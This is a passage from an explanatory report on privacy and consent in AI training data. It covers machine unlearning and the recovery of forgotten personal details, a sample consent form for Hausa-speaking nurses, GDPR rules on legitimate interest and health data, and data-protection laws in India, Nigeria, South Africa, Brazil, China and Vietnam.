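If the developer fine-tuned the generator on all the posts, every dialogue depends on every post. Strictly, withdrawing one post would then mean discarding the whole dataset. Differential privacy, which limits each post's influence, offers a possible compromise, but it may not satisfy a nurse who objects to the purpose. For data generated with differential privacy, Ponomareva and colleagues recommend recording where each dataset came from and how developers generated it, and warn that untracked reuse could gradually weaken the privacy guarantee.

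Copies are harder still to remove. The developer can publish a list of withdrawn dialogues and ask users to delete them, but usually can't check whether they did. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (2026) explains that deletion is difficult to verify even within connected databases, where summaries and other derived data can still reveal a deleted value. New data can also make that value easier to infer.

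### Can a trained model forget?

A developer can remove a text's influence on a model by retraining it from scratch without the text and any data derived from it. For a large model, this is too expensive to do after every request. Machine unlearning is a cheaper method that adjusts the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. A common approach reverses ordinary training by changing the model's parameters to make the unwanted text less probable, while training on other examples helps preserve the model's general abilities.

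*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether unlearning methods erase private details or only hide them. The researchers invented 400 people and trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to memorise each person's birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They then applied five unlearning methods to a few of these details.

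After one unlearning method, a model asked for a postcode replied with nonsense. But the method had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking. The researchers recovered up to 97% of the "forgotten" postcodes by picking the least likely letter or digit, whichever the postcode format required, at each position.

Another method taught the model to give answers such as "I don't know". When the researchers restricted the model's output to digits that could form a plausible birth year, its answers were on average within a year of the truth. A fifth method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), resisted these simple tests better, but a wider search still found traces of the postcodes.

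The 97% figure measures correct characters, not complete postcodes, and the postcode test covered only five people. The overall result is still convincing because the same test on a model trained without the details revealed nothing.

Hu and colleagues needed access to the model's probabilities for each token, which anyone who downloads an open model has but an ordinary chatbot user doesn't. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that prompts can bring back unlearned content even without that access, including from closed models. It also cites research in which later fine-tuning, even on unrelated material, had the same effect. But *Sleeping Secrets* found that explicit unlearning almost eliminated recovery through fine-tuning.

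Forgotten content can also return when a developer compresses a model to run on cheaper hardware. Compression (quantization) rounds each parameter to one of a small number of values. If unlearning changed a parameter from 0.512 to 0.514 and compression rounds both to 0.5, the change disappears. In *QUAIL* (2026), 4-bit compression rounded more than 99.9% of parameters to the same value before and after unlearning. The paper reports that compression can restore 80% or more of the forgotten knowledge.

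*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and also found that 4-bit compression restored forgotten content, even in models that had passed tests before compression. Milder 8-bit compression was harmless in that study, but it sometimes restored knowledge in *QUAIL*. Hu and colleagues found that compression alone recovered little of the private information in their study. Results for general knowledge may therefore not apply to phone numbers, and a developer needs to test the compressed model that people will use.

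In a test closer to the synthetic-data case, Xue trained a small model on questions and answers that a larger model had generated from 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Xue then used NPO to make the small model unlearn the material linked to each of three contributors. Before unlearning, the small model could reconstruct 76% of the answers from partial prompts. Afterwards, it could still reconstruct 50%, 88% and 79% of the answers linked to the three contributors.

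Weak unlearning settings may partly explain the result, and Xue ran each test only once. But the result is consistent with a problem that is especially likely with generated data. Several synthetic texts can contain the same fact, so a model may retain that fact after unlearning one contributor's records.

Anthropic's terms for Claude users reflect these limits. The company promises to leave a user's chats out of future training, but not to remove them from existing models. A developer probably couldn't keep a promise of complete withdrawal at any time.

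### What a consent form could say

A project that pays Hausa-speaking nurses to write seed texts could give them this explanation, aloud and in Hausa:

> A computer program will use your text to write new texts. It may write hundreds, and some may repeat things you wrote. We will use them to train a health chatbot in Hausa. Please do not write about a real patient, relative or colleague, even without a name. You can say no to generated texts and still do the other work for the same pay. We will ask you separately whether we may publish the generated texts, and again before we use them for anything else. Until 1 June you can call this number and withdraw without giving a reason. You keep your pay, and we delete your text and every text made from it. After 1 June we will train the chatbot. If you withdraw then, we will stop using your text, but the chatbot may keep what it has learned. We also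 cannot take back copies that other people have downloaded.

The deadline makes the promise realistic, but the developer can keep that promise only by delaying publication until the deadline passes and recording which texts went into each prompt.

### Can consent work at this scale?

Some developers would argue that consent can't be the main protection for training data. Nobody could contact everyone who appears in CommonPool's 12.8 billion image-caption pairs, and people who are asked often accept the terms without reading them. Filters, differential privacy and invented seeds protect people without requiring them to understand a form. They can also protect the patient in the nurse's post, whom the developer would have to identify before asking for consent.

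This argument is convincing for third-party subjects but less so for authors. Developers can't contact everyone because they chose to collect from so many people, and they could use fewer or different seeds. Small-language projects in particular can often ask for permission, as the Kenyan project did with roughly 4,700 speakers. Lee and colleagues favour asking in advance, because many people don't know that companies scrape their work and so can't opt out.

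The technical safeguards are also imperfect, since OpenAI's filter missed about a fifth of the personal details in Hausa text. Even perfect safeguards would only prevent leaks of personal data. A speaker may not want a company to sell an artificial voice based on her recordings, even if nobody could recognise her in it.

In the Kano case, the developer could ask the nurses for permission to use their words, and respect their answers. It would still have to remove their patients' medical histories or replace them with invented ones.

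## What does European data-protection law allow?

The GDPR can allow a developer to train a model on people's posts without their consent if the developer has a legitimate interest in doing so and those people's interests and rights don't outweigh it. Health information needs a further justification, which the developer in the Kano case would struggle to find. These rules still apply if the developer uses the posts only to generate other text, because collecting, filtering and rewriting posts all count as processing personal data.

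The GDPR covers companies established in the EU wherever the people in their data live. If the developer is a company in Germany, the nurse and the patient in Nigeria therefore have rights against it. The GDPR doesn't protect people who have died, but a post about a dead patient can still contain personal data about living relatives, for example if it mentions an inherited disease.

### From collecting posts to training the chatbot

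A company that decides why and how to process personal data is a controller, and it must have a legal ground for the processing. A company that processes personal data only on a controller's instructions is a processor.

| Step | Does it involve personal data? | Who is responsible? | Likely legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting the posts | Yes | The developer | Legitimate interest, plus an exception for health data |
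| Filtering them | Yes, because the filter has to read the details it removes | The developer | The same |
| Generating dialogues | Yes, if the posts still identify anyone | The developer; a firm that runs the generator is a processor, or another controller if it uses the prompts for its own purposes | The same |
| Publishing the dialogues | Only if someone can reasonably identify a person from them | The developer | None needed if the dialogues are anonymous; otherwise the same, but harder to justify |
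| Training the chatbot | Only if the dialogues contain personal data | Whoever trains it | As for publishing |

Filtering makes the later steps easier to justify, but it can't justify the collection, because by then the company has already copied the names and diagnoses. The GDPR may still apply to the later steps, since filters miss many Hausa names, and a village and a diagnosis can identify a patient even without a name.

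The company must also tell people that it has their data. If contacting each of them would take disproportionate effort, it can publish a notice instead. A notice in Hausa on the forum might reach many of the nurses but probably few of their patients.

### The legitimate-interest test

The French data-protection authority, CNIL, thinks AI developers are most likely to rely on legitimate interest because consent is hard to obtain, according to Inside Privacy's *CNIL publishes recommendations on legitimate interest as a legal basis*. A company that relies on legitimate interest must pass a three-part test.

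First, the interest must be lawful, clearly defined and real. CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* separates the purpose of the processing from the interest, which is the wider benefit someone hopes to gain. The Kano developer's purpose is to train a health chatbot. The developer's interest could be to make money or to make medical advice available in Hausa, and either could qualify. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, accepted that a commercial interest can be legitimate in a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold members' details to sponsors.

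Second, the processing must be necessary, which means that no less intrusive method would work as well. This is hard for the Kano developer to show, because it could pay nurses to write dialogues about invented patients, or it could use far fewer real posts. The developer would need evidence that 50,000 real posts produce a better chatbot than a few hundred checked by hand.

Third, the company must weigh its interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. It has to consider how sensitive the information is, what harm could follow and whether people could reasonably expect this use. The patient could not expect the nurse to write the post. The nurse could expect strangers to read it on a public forum, but she could hardly expect a foreign company to build a chatbot from it.

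Safeguards can shift the balance. Examples from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, include replacing names with invented ones and letting people opt out before training starts, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. In its advice on web scraping, CNIL suggests excluding some kinds of site, such as health forums, by default.

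People can also object to processing based on legitimate interest, for reasons related to their situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

### Health data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing information about health, ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and several other sensitive matters unless one of ten exceptions applies. Legitimate interest is not one of them, so passing the legitimate-interest test is not enough to process health data.

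The Court of Justice interprets "health data" broadly. In 2003 it ruled that a Swedish church volunteer had processed health data by writing on her website that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time. In 2024 it ruled that customers' online orders for pharmacy-only medicines were also health data, even though some customers might have been buying for someone else. A named patient's diagnosis is much more clearly health data than either of these.

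Three of the exceptions could matter to the Kano developer. One is explicit consent, but the nurse can't give it for her patient. Another covers information that people have clearly made public about themselves. It might cover what a nurse deliberately tells everyone on the forum about her own asthma, but not what she writes about a patient.

The third exception, for scientific research, needs a basis in EU or national law. German law, for example, allows researchers to use sensitive data without consent if their interests considerably outweigh those of the people concerned and they take suitable precautions. A university that builds a Hausa dataset for other researchers would have a better claim to this exception than a company training a commercial chatbot, but the university would still have to show that it needs real patients' details.

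The prohibition can apply to the developer's whole dataset even if many of the posts contain no health data. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court said that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at that point, a single sensitive item is enough to prohibit processing the whole set, unless an exception applies. Read literally, this would rule out most large-scale web scraping, because almost any large crawl contains information about somebody's illness or religion.

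### When a language reveals ethnic origin

Article 9 doesn't mention language, but a language can reveal someone's ethnic origin. In 2022 the Court ruled that details count as sensitive data if readers can deduce such facts from them. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required some officials to name their partners in a public declaration, which could reveal their sexual orientation.

How much a language reveals about a person's ethnic origin depends on who speaks it. Many West Africans from other ethnic groups use Hausa as a common language, so a post in Hausa is weak evidence that its writer is ethnically Hausa. Rengmitcha has only a handful of speakers, so a recording in it leaves little doubt about the speaker's ethnicity. A dialect or accent can narrow down someone's origin further.

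A company that labels its speakers by ethnic group clearly processes data about ethnic origin. The law is less clear about a company that stores text in a small language and draws no conclusions from it. Applying Article 9 to every such text would make it harder to build tools for minority languages than for English. But ignoring the connection between language and ethnicity would leave small communities unprotected if someone used the text to find their members.

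### Does a model contain personal data?

If a model contains personal data, a company needs a legal ground even to store the model, and people may be able to demand that the company correct or delete their data in it. If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR applies only to the training data and to the prompts and answers.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models store no personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and records abstract numerical relationships between them, and that these numbers don't relate to any particular person. A model may produce someone's real details, but it could do so by chance. On this view, a company can use a model even if its maker trained it unlawfully, as long as the company handles personal data in prompts and answers lawfully.

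In December 2024 the EDPB took a stricter position in its Opinion 28/2024. The Irish authority had asked when a model counts as anonymous, how developers can justify relying on legitimate interest, and how unlawful training affects later use of the model (EDPB, 2024). The EDPB decided that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities must judge each case. A presentation by the EDPB (2025) gives two conditions for anonymity. It must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data directly from the model, and very unlikely that anyone could obtain it by querying the model.

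The technical evidence supports the EDPB's approach. Zhang and Mireshghallah got real email addresses out of a large model by asking for them, which could work whether or not the parameters held them in readable form. Hamburg's point about chance is a good reason to test for memorisation, as Luo and colleagues did, but not to assume that there is none. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court found in a copyright case that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics. Copyright law sets a different test, but the ruling makes it harder to argue that parameters can't contain specific text.

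A company that fine-tunes a generator on the Kano posts and calls the generator anonymous would therefore need evidence, such as canary audit results.

### Using a model that someone trained unlawfully

Hamburg's authority and the EDPB also disagree about the consequences of unlawful training. For the EDPB, they depend on whether the model is anonymous and who uses it:

- If the model contains personal data and the company that trained it also uses it, the authority has to decide whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too.
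- If the model contains personal data and another company uses it, that company should first make suitable checks, for example on whether a court or an authority has found that the training broke the law.
- If the model is truly anonymous, the unlawful training doesn't affect later use. The GDPR then applies only to any new personal data that a company processes with the model.

Because of these rules, the developer in the Kano case should look into how any generator it downloads was trained, although many model makers publish too little for a thorough check. Another company that later adopts the chatbot should ask how the developer obtained the posts. Authorities can fine a developer that broke the law and, in serious cases, order it to delete the dataset or even the model.

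### Are the dialogues anonymous?

The dialogues raise the same question, even though a model wrote them. The EDPB's presentation mentions three criteria that European authorities have long used to judge anonymity: whether someone can single out a person, link records about the same person or infer something about them. A dialogue that keeps a patient's village and rare illness fails the first criterion. Changing other facts may not help, because false information about an identifiable person is still personal data.

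The answer can also depend on who holds the data. *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided in September 2025, concerned comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had replaced the writers' names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could match the codes to the names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the writers that Deloitte might receive their comments.

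The Court agreed with the EDPS that an opinion is information about the person who expresses it. It also agreed that the SRB had to tell people about likely recipients when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify those people. But it held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the people in it, rejecting the EDPS's broader view that such data is always personal data for everyone.

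If the Kano developer replaces the nurses' and patients' names with codes, removes other revealing details and sends the posts to a research partner, the posts may not be personal data for the partner. They are still personal data for the developer, which can look up the names, so the developer must tell people about the partner.

Publishing the dialogues is different because anyone can then read them, including the patient's neighbours. A developer that argues that recipients can't identify people has to consider everyone who might download the dataset. The ruling therefore helps a company that shares data with a few partners under strict conditions much more than one that publishes its dataset online.

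### Rulings on training with users' posts

Authorities and courts have dealt mainly with social media companies that train models on their own users' posts. In August 2024 the Irish authority asked Ireland's High Court to stop the social network X from training its chatbot Grok on European users' public posts. X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected for this between 7 May and 1 August, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the training had been lawful. The authority opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

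Meta also paused its plans in 2024 at the Irish authority's request. In 2025 it announced a new plan to train its models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram, starting on 27 May. It added clearer notices and an easier objection form, and the Irish authority did not block the plan. A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training.

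The court refused on 23 May 2025. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest in training its models and had no equally effective alternative that was less intrusive. It gave weight to the steps Meta had taken to protect users, who could make their posts private or object. Meta had also said it would remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. The court recognised that some posts would contain sensitive information about other people, but held that Meta did not set out to use such information in training. It also held that the prohibition in Article 9 would take effect for those people only once they asked Meta to remove their data. It drew on a 2019 Court of Justice ruling about search engines for this reasoning.

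This reading of Article 9 makes large-scale training possible, but it gives little protection to people who don't know that a post about them exists. It is also hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on mixed datasets. The Cologne court assessed the case only provisionally because the proceedings were urgent, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on this reading.

Other challenges in Germany also failed, but without a court finding the training lawful. Hamburg's authority had begun an urgent procedure against Meta but dropped it after the Cologne decision because it preferred a common European approach. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected a Dutch foundation's request because the matter was not urgent enough.

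The Kano developer can't rely much on the Cologne decision. Meta could notify its users and let them object in advance, but the developer has no relationship with the nurses. The developer also chose the forum for its health information, so it can't say that it collected the diagnoses by accident.

### The proposed Article 88bis

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It would have added an Article 88c to the GDPR, stating that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that the processing of personal data would still have to be necessary, and that people's interests could still override it.

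The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, changed its mind about this article. In April 2026 governments opposed it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A later draft mentioned legitimate interest only in a recital, an explanatory passage that creates no rule of its own. In September the Irish government, which was chairing the negotiations, put the article back as Article 88bis. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and announced it the same day in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

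That position is not law. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, gives these conditions for the use of personal data in AI:

- A company may rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when it develops or operates an AI system or model. It doesn't need consent, but it must still weigh its interest against those of the people concerned.
- Safeguards and the right to object apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal ground.
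- Sensitive data, such as health information, may be in training data only incidentally. A company may not collect it on purpose.
- A company that finds sensitive data must delete it. If this is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties.

The condition on sensitive data would exclude the Kano developer because it collects health posts deliberately. A company that crawls the whole Hausa web and happens to copy the same forum might qualify, at least until it finds the diagnoses. The rule could therefore give companies a reason not to check their data for sensitive information.

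The Commission had also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed this in a joint opinion in February 2026 (summarised in SCL, *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (reported in White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

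The Council kept the existing definition but added a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data. According to Cornelißen, such data would not be personal for a third party who can't identify anyone, as in *EDPS v SRB*. It would become personal again if the third party passed it to someone who can identify people. Processors would always be subject to the GDPR, so a firm that runs a generator on the Kano developer's instructions couldn't use this rule.

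### Legal certainty or "digital expropriation"?

Supporters argue that developers need to know their legal ground before they invest in training a model. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from a Brussels research centre, counts the Commission's version of the article among the proposal's gains because it removes uncertainty that has held back AI development in Europe. It also suggests that developers and the people in the data share an interest in linguistic and cultural diversity. The *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) objects to the draft that used only a recital, arguing that countries could interpret it differently.

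Disagreements between data-protection authorities in different countries are a problem. In May 2025, Hamburg's authority was preparing to act against a Meta plan that the Irish authority had decided not to block. A small company that wants to train a Hausa chatbot can't afford to fight such disputes the way Meta can.

In *AI* (2026), the Austrian privacy group noyb calls the Council's text "digital expropriation". Its founder, Max Schrems, argues that AI companies' profits would typically override people's right to privacy. The group points out that the article would cover people who have never used an AI company's products, and messages they wrote decades ago. It expects the largest American companies to benefit most because they hold the most data. It also argues that the Council's safeguards add nothing, since the GDPR already includes the right to object and the duty to take protective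 measures.

The group is largely right about the safeguards. People can already object when a company relies on legitimate interest. Extending that right to AI processing on other grounds would add a little, but the unconditional right to object that the Commission had proposed would have been stronger. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by European teachers' unions about the September draft, criticises the Council for also removing the Commission's specific protections for children. After that statement, the Council restored a reference to the right to object.

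Cornelißen's account does not support the claim that AI processing would automatically be lawful, because the balancing test would remain. The unions argue more carefully that once a law names AI development as a legitimate interest, authorities may presume that it benefits society and give it more weight. The effect would depend on how courts apply the test. This uncertainty also weakens the argument for legal certainty, since developers would still have to argue about the balance in each case. The EDPB already accepts that legitimate interest can justify training. The article would mostly settle the first part of the legitimate-interest test, which has rarely been the hardest.

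Common interests don't settle the argument either. A health chatbot could benefit Hausa speakers as a group, but the patient described in the nurse's post would bear the privacy risk and might never use the chatbot.

EU governments remain divided. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain wants companies to keep justifying their use of real data and to anonymise it, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia object to singling out one technology in a law meant to cover all technologies. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany had pushed for wider changes to the GDPR, and noyb counts it among the supporters of the AI article, so its vote was not a vote for stricter privacy rules.

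Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027 and then negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. Its two lead negotiators disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla, from the centre-right, wants real deregulation and argues that Europe won't have leading technology companies unless they can use data. Ströbele Romero reports that other members have proposed more than 1,500 amendments.

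The Council wants to make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive requests from people asking what data the companies hold about them. This less prominent change could also affect people whose posts become seeds. In November 2026 the news site netzpolitik.org reported, in its *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage, on a study in which the European Trade Union Institute expects the Commission's proposal to weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used data-access requests to defend their rights at work. The nurse in Kano could use one to find out whether the developer has her posts, and without an answer she would have little reason to object.

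## What do data-protection laws outside Europe require of multilingual collection?

India, Nigeria, South Africa, Brazil, China and Vietnam all regulate the use of people's posts as training material. They differ on whether a company needs consent, whether the rules cover public posts, and when the data may leave the country. A developer that collects text in several languages may therefore have to follow several sets of rules for one dataset. In the Kano case, Nigerian law would probably require the patients' consent for the collection, even if the developer has no office in Nigeria.

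Six data-protection laws outside Europe share much of their structure with the GDPR: India's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, the *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023*, South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act, Brazil's General Data Protection Law, China's Personal Information Protection Law and Vietnam's Law on Personal Data Protection.

| Country | Legal ground for seed text | Information people have made public | Research | Sending data abroad | Reach over foreign developers | Penalties and enforcement |
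|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Consent or a short list of uses | Outside the law if the person published it | Exempt under set standards | Allowed unless the government restricts it | Only if they offer goods or services in India | Main duties start in May 2027 |
| Nigeria | Legitimate interest is possible, but not for health data | No exclusion | For health data, needs a basis in another law | Needs adequate protection or an exception such as consent | Anyone who processes data about people in Nigeria | Up to 2% of revenue or a fixed sum, whichever is greater; several large fines |
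| South Africa | Legitimate interest is possible, but not for health data | Exception for health data that people deliberately published about themselves | Allowed for health data under conditions | Needs adequate protection or an exception such as consent | Only if they use equipment or other means in South Africa | Up to 10 million rand; first fine in 2023 |
| Brazil | Legitimate interest is possible, but not for health data | No consent needed for ordinary data, but other duties remain | Allowed for Brazilian public or non-profit bodies | Needs an adequate destination, standard clauses or another listed ground | Covers data collected in Brazil | Up to 2% of Brazilian revenue; Meta's training suspended in 2024 |
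| China | Consent or a listed ground; no legitimate interest | Reasonable use allowed, with limits | No general exemption | Official assessment, standard contract or certification, depending on volume | If they serve or analyse people in China | Up to 5% of revenue; Didi fined 8 billion yuan in 2022 |
| Vietnam | Consent, with few exceptions | No general exclusion | No general exemption | Needs an impact assessment | Covers data about Vietnamese citizens | Up to 5% of revenue for unlawful transfers; in force since January 2026 |

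### India leaves out what people publish about themselves

India's Act does not apply to personal data that the person concerned has made public. Its example is a blogger who reveals personal details on social media. A company can then copy those details for any lawful purpose without asking her.

The exclusion depends on who published the information. If the nurse's post were on an Indian forum, the law would not cover what she wrote about her own asthma. It would still protect the patient's diagnosis, because the patient neither published it nor caused anyone else to. A developer would therefore have to separate what writers reveal about themselves from what they reveal about others. Filters are poorly suited to this. For example, SPY, a collection of medical and legal questions, labels only the asker's details, so a filter trained on it would remove details that Indian law leaves unprotected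 and miss the details about other people that the law protects.

A company may process protected data only with consent or for a use listed in the Act, such as responding to a medical emergency. Training a model is not a listed use. The Act has no general ground like legitimate interest, and it does not set stricter rules for health data.

Under India's data-protection law, people must be able to read the request for consent in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the Indian constitution. Bhili, which has about 10 million speakers, is not one of them. A project that records Bhili speakers could comply with the language rule by offering a notice in Hindi, but the speakers' consent would still have to be informed.

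India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act has a wide research exemption. It covers processing that is necessary for research, archiving or statistics, as long as the company follows official standards and makes no decision about a particular person. The Act doesn't define research or limit it to universities, so a company could argue that training a model qualifies, though that argument is weaker for a chatbot it is about to sell. India's Data Protection Board has no power to issue guidance, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of India, Explained*, so it can't settle the question that way.

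India's data-protection law covers a foreign developer only if its processing is connected with offering goods or services to people in India. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates, in *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, concludes that a company abroad could profile people in India for research without triggering the law. Likewise, the law would not cover a German company that copied an Indian forum to build a Hindi chatbot for customers in Germany, but it would apply if the company sold the chatbot in India.

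Most of India's data-protection rules have not yet taken effect. The definitions and the provisions that set up the Board took effect on 13 November 2025. Registration of consent managers, companies that help people give and withdraw consent, began a year later. The main duties, people's rights and the penalties start on 13 May 2027. Mondaq's *MeitY plans to cut short DPDP compliance timeline* describes a 2026 government proposal to bring some duties forward, but *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026) still gave the May 2027 date in mid-November.

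India's Data Protection Board had no chairperson or members on 14 November 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). The government had invited applications in May. Until the new duties start, rules from 2011 require companies in India to get consent for sensitive information such as medical records, unless the information is freely available to the public.

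From May 2027, the duties in India's new law will apply to any protected data a developer still holds, even in posts collected earlier, because storing data counts as processing. Using that data without a legal ground could then bring a penalty of up to 500 million rupees (roughly US$5 million). The maximum penalty for failing to keep data secure is five times as high, according to *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (Indian government's PIB, 2025).

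### South Africa and Brazil

South Africa's law lists a person's language among its examples of personal information, so it covers a label such as "Zulu speaker" on an identifiable person's recording. Its stricter rules for sensitive information apply to ethnic origin, which a person's language may suggest but doesn't prove.

Those stricter rules also apply to health information. The exceptions include consent and information that people have deliberately made public about themselves. A company could use a South African nurse's public post about her own asthma, but not her post about a patient's diagnosis. Researchers can use health information without consent if the research serves a public interest and requires the information, or if asking for consent would take disproportionate effort. They must also protect people's privacy.

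Brazil's law doesn't require consent for ordinary information that people have clearly made public about themselves, but those people keep their other rights. Anyone who reuses public data must also consider why it was public. Companies can't rely on legitimate interest to process health data. The law has a research exception, but only for public or non-profit bodies established in Brazil. A foreign university would probably need a Brazilian partner to use it, which gives local research groups some bargaining power.

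On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data-protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training generative AI on Brazilians' posts, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it failed to comply. Meta had relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis. The ANPD found that the company had not explained the change clearly, had made it hard to object and had not protected children's data properly. It also doubted that people who had shared posts with friends years earlier could have expected this use.

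The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August 2024 after Meta agreed to notify users and provide a simpler objection form that people without an account could also use. Meta also had to exclude data from the accounts of people under 18 until the ANPD decided otherwise. In December 2024 the ANPD told X to stop using children's data to train its AI.

The order against Meta led to better information for people and an easier way to refuse, but not to a consent requirement. The Cologne court accepted a similar arrangement in 2025.

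### China checks where training data comes from

China's privacy law has no legitimate-interest ground. It allows companies to use, within a reasonable scope, information that people have published themselves or that others have published lawfully. Companies can't use the information if the person refuses, and they need consent if the use would seriously affect that person. The nurse's post would probably not qualify, because she had no right to publish her patient's diagnosis.

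Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China must also follow rules from August 2023, which require them to use training data from lawful sources and to have consent or another legal ground for any personal information in it. The rules don't apply to research groups that develop a model without offering it to the public.

In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published requirements that later became the basis for a national standard. Before collecting from a source, a company must check a sample, and it can't use the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. It must also keep records of where the material came from and respect rules such as a robots.txt file that bars collection.

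These records could help with withdrawals, but the 5% test mostly concerns political and social content, so a forum full of patients' names could pass it. The document also calls for several sources in each language, which is easy in Chinese and English but much harder in a minority language with only one or two active websites.

China's rules on sending personal data abroad get stricter as the number of people in the data rises. Under rules from March 2024, a company that exports sensitive information about fewer than 10,000 people in a year generally needs a standard contract or certification. At 10,000 or more, it needs a government security assessment. If the 50,000 posts came from a Chinese health forum and described 50,000 patients, the company would need the assessment. For a few thousand posts, it would need only the contract or certification, though it would still need the patients'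 separate consent.

### Vietnam counts foreign AI services as transfers

Vietnam's law took effect on 1 January 2026. It relies mainly on consent and covers foreign companies involved in processing Vietnamese citizens' data.

Vietnamese law has an unusually clear definition of a data transfer abroad for synthetic data. It includes using a platform outside Vietnam to process personal data collected in the country. A researcher in Hanoi who pastes a patient's post into a chatbot hosted in the United States has therefore transferred data abroad, even if no copy stays there. The sender must file an impact assessment within 60 days of the first transfer.

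The law also prohibits buying and selling personal data unless another law permits it, with a maximum fine of ten times the proceeds. A company that sold Vietnamese dialogues in which patients were identifiable could break this rule as well as the consent rules.

Small companies and start-ups can postpone some duties, including impact assessments, for five years unless they handle sensitive data directly or process data about large numbers of people. A small group that collects folk tales might benefit, but one that collects health posts would not.

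### Collecting the Kano posts

Nigeria's data-protection act covers a foreign developer that processes personal data about someone in Nigeria, even if the developer sells nothing there. A Hausa-language forum may also contain posts by people in Niger, whom this rule does not protect. They would have to rely on Niger's own law.

Legitimate interest is harder to use in Nigeria than under the GDPR. A developer in Nigeria can't use this ground if people would not reasonably expect the processing, as in the Kano case, whereas under the GDPR those expectations are one factor in the balancing test.

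The Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) sets further conditions for relying on legitimate interest in its *General Application and Implementation Directive (GAID) 2025*, which took effect on 19 September 2025, according to Anigbogu in *From principles to practice*. A company must assess its legitimate interest before it starts processing data and document another legal ground compatible with that interest, such as a contract or the public interest. The Act requires only that the interest not be incompatible with the other grounds. The NDPC's reading would leave little room for a purely commercial interest, but the Act prevails over the directive if they conflict.

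The patient's diagnosis is a bigger problem because health data needs consent or another specific exception. Nigerian law has no exception for information that people have made public, so the developer would need the nurse's consent even to use what she wrote about her own asthma. The exception for medical care applies only under a professional or similar provider with a duty of confidentiality. Scientific research needs a basis in another law.

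The Act allows someone to consent for another person with that person's permission. The nurse could ask the patient and pass on the agreement, but the developer would have to be able to prove that the patient agreed. That may be practical for 20 carefully chosen cases, but probably not for 50,000 old posts.

The nurse could also face legal trouble. The Act exempts purely personal activities, but not if they violate someone's right to privacy. The NDPC's examples of risky conduct include disclosing personal data in writing and sharing it with any platform. A developer that pays nurses for real cases may therefore expose the nurses to complaints as well as compromise their patients' privacy.

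The developer must also file an impact assessment before starting, because the project involves health data and a transfer abroad. A data-protection officer accredited by the NDPC must check and sign the assessment.

### Sending the posts abroad

Nigeria's Act allows a transfer if a law, a contract or another approved arrangement gives the data adequate protection. It also allows some transfers without that protection, such as those based on informed consent or an important public interest. A German developer could argue that the GDPR provides adequate protection because it resembles Nigerian law. If the NDPC hasn't assessed Germany, the developer can't treat the lack of a decision as approval.

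The NDPC's directive is inconsistent about whether transfers need consent. One article requires consent before any transfer to a country the NDPC has not recognised as adequate, but the directive's audit form also accepts approved contracts and the Act's other exceptions. The Act prevails over the directive, so consent is probably not always necessary. The Kano developer needs consent for the health data anyway, so it could ask for consent to the transfer at the same time.

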